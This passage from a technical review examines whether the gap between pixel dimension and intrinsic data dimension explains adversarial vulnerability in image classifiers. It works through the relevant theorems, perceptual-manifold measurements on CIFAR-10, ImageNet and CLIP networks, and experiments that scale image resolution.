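An attacker can combine the shifts of different clusters into an off-manifold perturbation that flips the label. Its ℓ2 length is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{c\,\sqrt{k\,(n-d)\,\tau^2}},$$

where c is the share of the clusters that have the rarer label. The length falls as the dimension gap n − d grows, but the assumptions allow τ² to be at most of order d/n. If τ² equals d/n, the bound is

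$$\frac1c\sqrt{\frac dk}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-d}}.$$

The last factor is the same as in Melamed and colleagues' theorem, and it is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 with d = 26. Adding pixels would therefore lower the bound by less than half a percent. Haldar and colleagues also find that on-manifold perturbations need an ℓ2 length similar to or slightly smaller than that of off-manifold ones, so their theorem doesn't show that off-manifold directions are more vulnerable in this norm.

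Their most striking result is that the off-manifold perturbation shrinks to zero in the ℓ∞ norm as the gap grows, while the bound for on-manifold perturbations does not. But the signal in their model has the same length however many pixels there are, so the average pixel value also shrinks, in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Relative to that average, the off-manifold perturbation doesn't shrink as the gap grows. Photographs keep the same range of brightness at every resolution, so for them the theorem doesn't predict that ever smaller changes per pixel are enough to fool the classifier.

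The assumptions also rule out the usual benchmarks, because one assumption implies that the number of clusters is at most about a tenth of d. That allows two clusters for d = 26 and one for d = 13, while MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each. The theorem therefore describes how a gap can matter in very high-dimensional signals, but it doesn't provide a calculation for image datasets.

### The inputs a network is sure about

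Salvatore and colleagues study the off-manifold directions through the network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they define as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start from images of uniform random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no adversarial robustness, the samples of a class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 and a two-neighbour dimension estimate of at least 500. For real photographs of a class, these figures are about 10 and 20. The gap was similar for an ImageNet network (more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions) and for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's samples for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as its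 samples for "a photo of a bedroom", and all of them looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that so large a set must come close to every image, including photographs of other classes. They support this with a toy model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{n-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

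where R is the root-mean-square radius. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks, each of which contributes 1/6. The second is the distance by which the image lies outside the ellipsoid in the directions that it has. With n = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, nearly the 512 that separates two random images. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, they report a squared distance of about 50. The formula gives only 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

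The second term also shows that a set's distance from other images depends on its width in each direction, not just on its dimension. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 has d = 3,072, but its squared distance from a random image is about 470.

This weakens the comparison between networks and people. Any clear photograph of a cat still looks like a cat with a little random noise added, so the set of all images that people would call a cat also has 3,072 dimensions. The figure of 20 describes the photographs in a dataset, a much smaller collection than the images people would recognize. A fair comparison would measure how far the networks' sets and people's sets extend in each direction. The networks' sets probably extend much farther, since they include pictures that look like static.

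Concentration of measure already explains why noise lies close to every class. Noise images are uniformly spread over the cube, so the theorems on the cube apply to them without any limit from density. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend these theorems to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. If a class region fills a share V of the cube, all but a share $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$ of the cube lies within

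$$\epsilon+\sqrt{\ln(1/V)/\pi}$$

of it. For a network that divides the cube evenly among ten classes, 99% of noise images lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2.1 of every class. Conversely, if half of the noise images had a squared distance of more than 100 from a class region, that region could fill at most one part in 10¹³⁶ of the cube. These regions can therefore differ enormously in volume even though all of them have full dimension.

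### Eighteen networks on the same images

If large perceptual manifolds cause adversarial examples, robust networks should have smaller manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70% at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Samples from the more robust networks had lower dimension, but even for the most robust networks the participation ratio was about 250 and the two-neighbour estimate was about 150. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from near 0 for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional.

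For one network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples looked like their class. For a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, samples with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 showed recognizable horses, dogs and deer. The participation ratio also fell as robust accuracy rose in experiments on robust ImageNet networks.

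Two features of the method produce part of this correlation. First, the search starts from noise, which varies in all directions. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the samples are still nearly pure noise and keep its high dimension. The high dimension and the short distance then both result from the network's output being easy to change. Second, the distance is measured to the point where the search ends, which isn't the nearest possible one. The distance of 600 is more than the 512 between two random images.

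The fixed 90% confidence threshold also matters. Robust networks typically give 60% to 70% confidence to the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The threshold therefore selects unusually strong examples for a robust network and average ones for an ordinary network, which should make the robust network's set smaller. Searches that started from photographs of other classes gave distances closely related to those from noise and slightly shorter, so the trend isn't limited to starting from noise.

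The comparison still gives an argument against codimension as the cause. All 18 networks classify the same dataset, so n and d are the same for each. Codimension therefore cannot explain why their robust accuracies span more than 70 points. Most of these networks are robust because their makers trained them on perturbed images, and this training also labels points off the manifold.

### Larger pictures of the same things

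Codimension changes when the same pictures are used at several sizes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on their three datasets (vegetable seeds, dishes and generated pictures) at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side, which raises n from 12,288 to 480,000. At each size they combined four architectures with four kinds of training or defence, for 64 networks per dataset and 192 in total. They attacked each network to find the smallest change to each picture that fooled it, and recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value) that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

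The table converts this error into an ℓ2 length for the most robust network at each size.

| Dataset | ℓ2 length at 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Factor by which the squared error fell from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 15 |
| Food-30 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| ResynthDB | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 23 |

Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the number of pixel values by 39. If the larger pictures were only pixel copies of the small ones, the theorem for enlarged MNIST implies that the squared error per pixel needed to fool the best possible classifier would stay constant and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation would grow 6.25-fold. If the ℓ2 length stayed constant, as the cube theorem suggests for images spread evenly over the cube, the squared error per pixel would fall 39-fold. The measurements lie between these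 predictions. The networks became more vulnerable per pixel, but for VegSeed and Food-30 an attacker needed a longer ℓ2 perturbation at 400 pixels than at 64.

The figures depend on which network is chosen as the best. For VegSeed at 64 pixels, one adversarially trained network was far ahead of the others. If an adversarially trained ResNet-50 is used for VegSeed at every size, the squared error falls by a factor of 5.6, as for Food-30. On ResynthDB the error for this architecture fell 235-fold, so even the ℓ2 length shrank, from 0.80 to 0.32. The clues that identify a picture's generator may lie in faint textures that a small change can erase.

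The networks based on CLIP resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so they always receive 150,528 values. Without a defence, the squared error for Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the picture size rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The number of inputs to the network can't be the reason, because it stayed the same. A likely reason is that the attacker changes the picture before the network resizes it. A change to a 64-pixel picture becomes a coarse, blurred pattern when the picture is enlarged, while a change to a 400-pixel picture can also contain fine detail that the network responds to.

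Increasing the resolution raises n − d, but it changes other things too. The images hold more detail at 400 pixels, so their intrinsic dimension probably grows along with n, and the networks classify them more accurately. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability rises with resolution, but leave open whether geometry, the distribution of images or the design of the networks is responsible.

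The targeted attacks directly test the claim that photographs lie close to every class. At 400 pixels, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to move a picture into a chosen class was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the one needed to cause any misclassification, and 1.8 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest target class. The other classes are therefore not much farther away than the nearest one. This result doesn't depend on noise images or on an estimate of dimension.

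### Vulnerability and d across datasets

If low d within a large n caused vulnerability, datasets with a larger gap would be more vulnerable. The theorems predict hardly any difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. When Melamed and colleagues' subspace captures 95% of the variance, it has 153 dimensions for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10, and their lower bound on the gradient is only 7% higher for CIFAR-10. Yet networks are far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, even when images from both datasets have about 3,000 pixel values.

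The opposite prediction, that vulnerability rises with d itself, fits MNIST and CIFAR-10, because most estimates give CIFAR-10 about twice the dimension of MNIST. But two datasets are too few to establish a trend, and which of them has the higher dimension depends on the estimator. Haldar and colleagues obtain 13 for MNIST and 28 for CIFAR-10 from nearest neighbours, but 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10 from local principal component analysis, which counts the directions of greatest spread in small neighbourhoods.

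The three datasets of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues can be compared at equal n. At 400 pixels, the squared error needed to fool the best network is 18 times as large for Food-30 as for ResynthDB, so the pixel count leaves most of the difference unexplained. Their box measurements suggest that the difference may come from how close together the classes lie. At 64 pixels, the decay rate for a single class exceeds that for the whole dataset by 0.47 for VegSeed, 0.27 for Food-30 and 0.15 for ResynthDB. The best networks at that size are also most robust on VegSeed and least robust on ResynthDB. The classes of ResynthDB fill nearly as much space as the whole dataset, so they probably overlap more and lie closer together. Three datasets are too few to test this, and the order of VegSeed and Food-30 reverses at 400 pixels.

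### Effects of the data and effects of training

The distance between classes and the information lost when an image is shrunk are properties of the data, and no choice of network can change them. The gap between intrinsic and pixel dimension is also a property of the data, but by itself it puts no limit on robustness. The nearest-neighbour classifier is robust on the parallel sheets at any codimension. For manifolds in general, Fawzi and colleagues' nearest-point construction keeps at least half of the on-manifold robustness.

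The position of the decision boundary off the manifold depends on how the network is initialized and trained. Changing the starting weights moved it without affecting robustness within the subspace, and adversarial training moved it enough to raise the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks from 0% to more than 70%. When the codimension is large, ordinary training can leave the boundary close to the data in more directions. In Fawzi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, unrestricted perturbations could be about 30 times smaller than on-manifold ones, which suggests that ordinary networks lose most of their robustness off the manifold.

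It isn't yet clear whether vulnerability rises with resolution because images gain detail or because they gain pixels. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of digits, which adds no detail, and found that vulnerability still rose under ordinary training, though adversarial training largely removed the rise. Photographs do gain detail at higher resolution, so separating the two causes would require comparing networks trained on small photographs enlarged by copying pixels with networks trained on the sharp originals at the same size.
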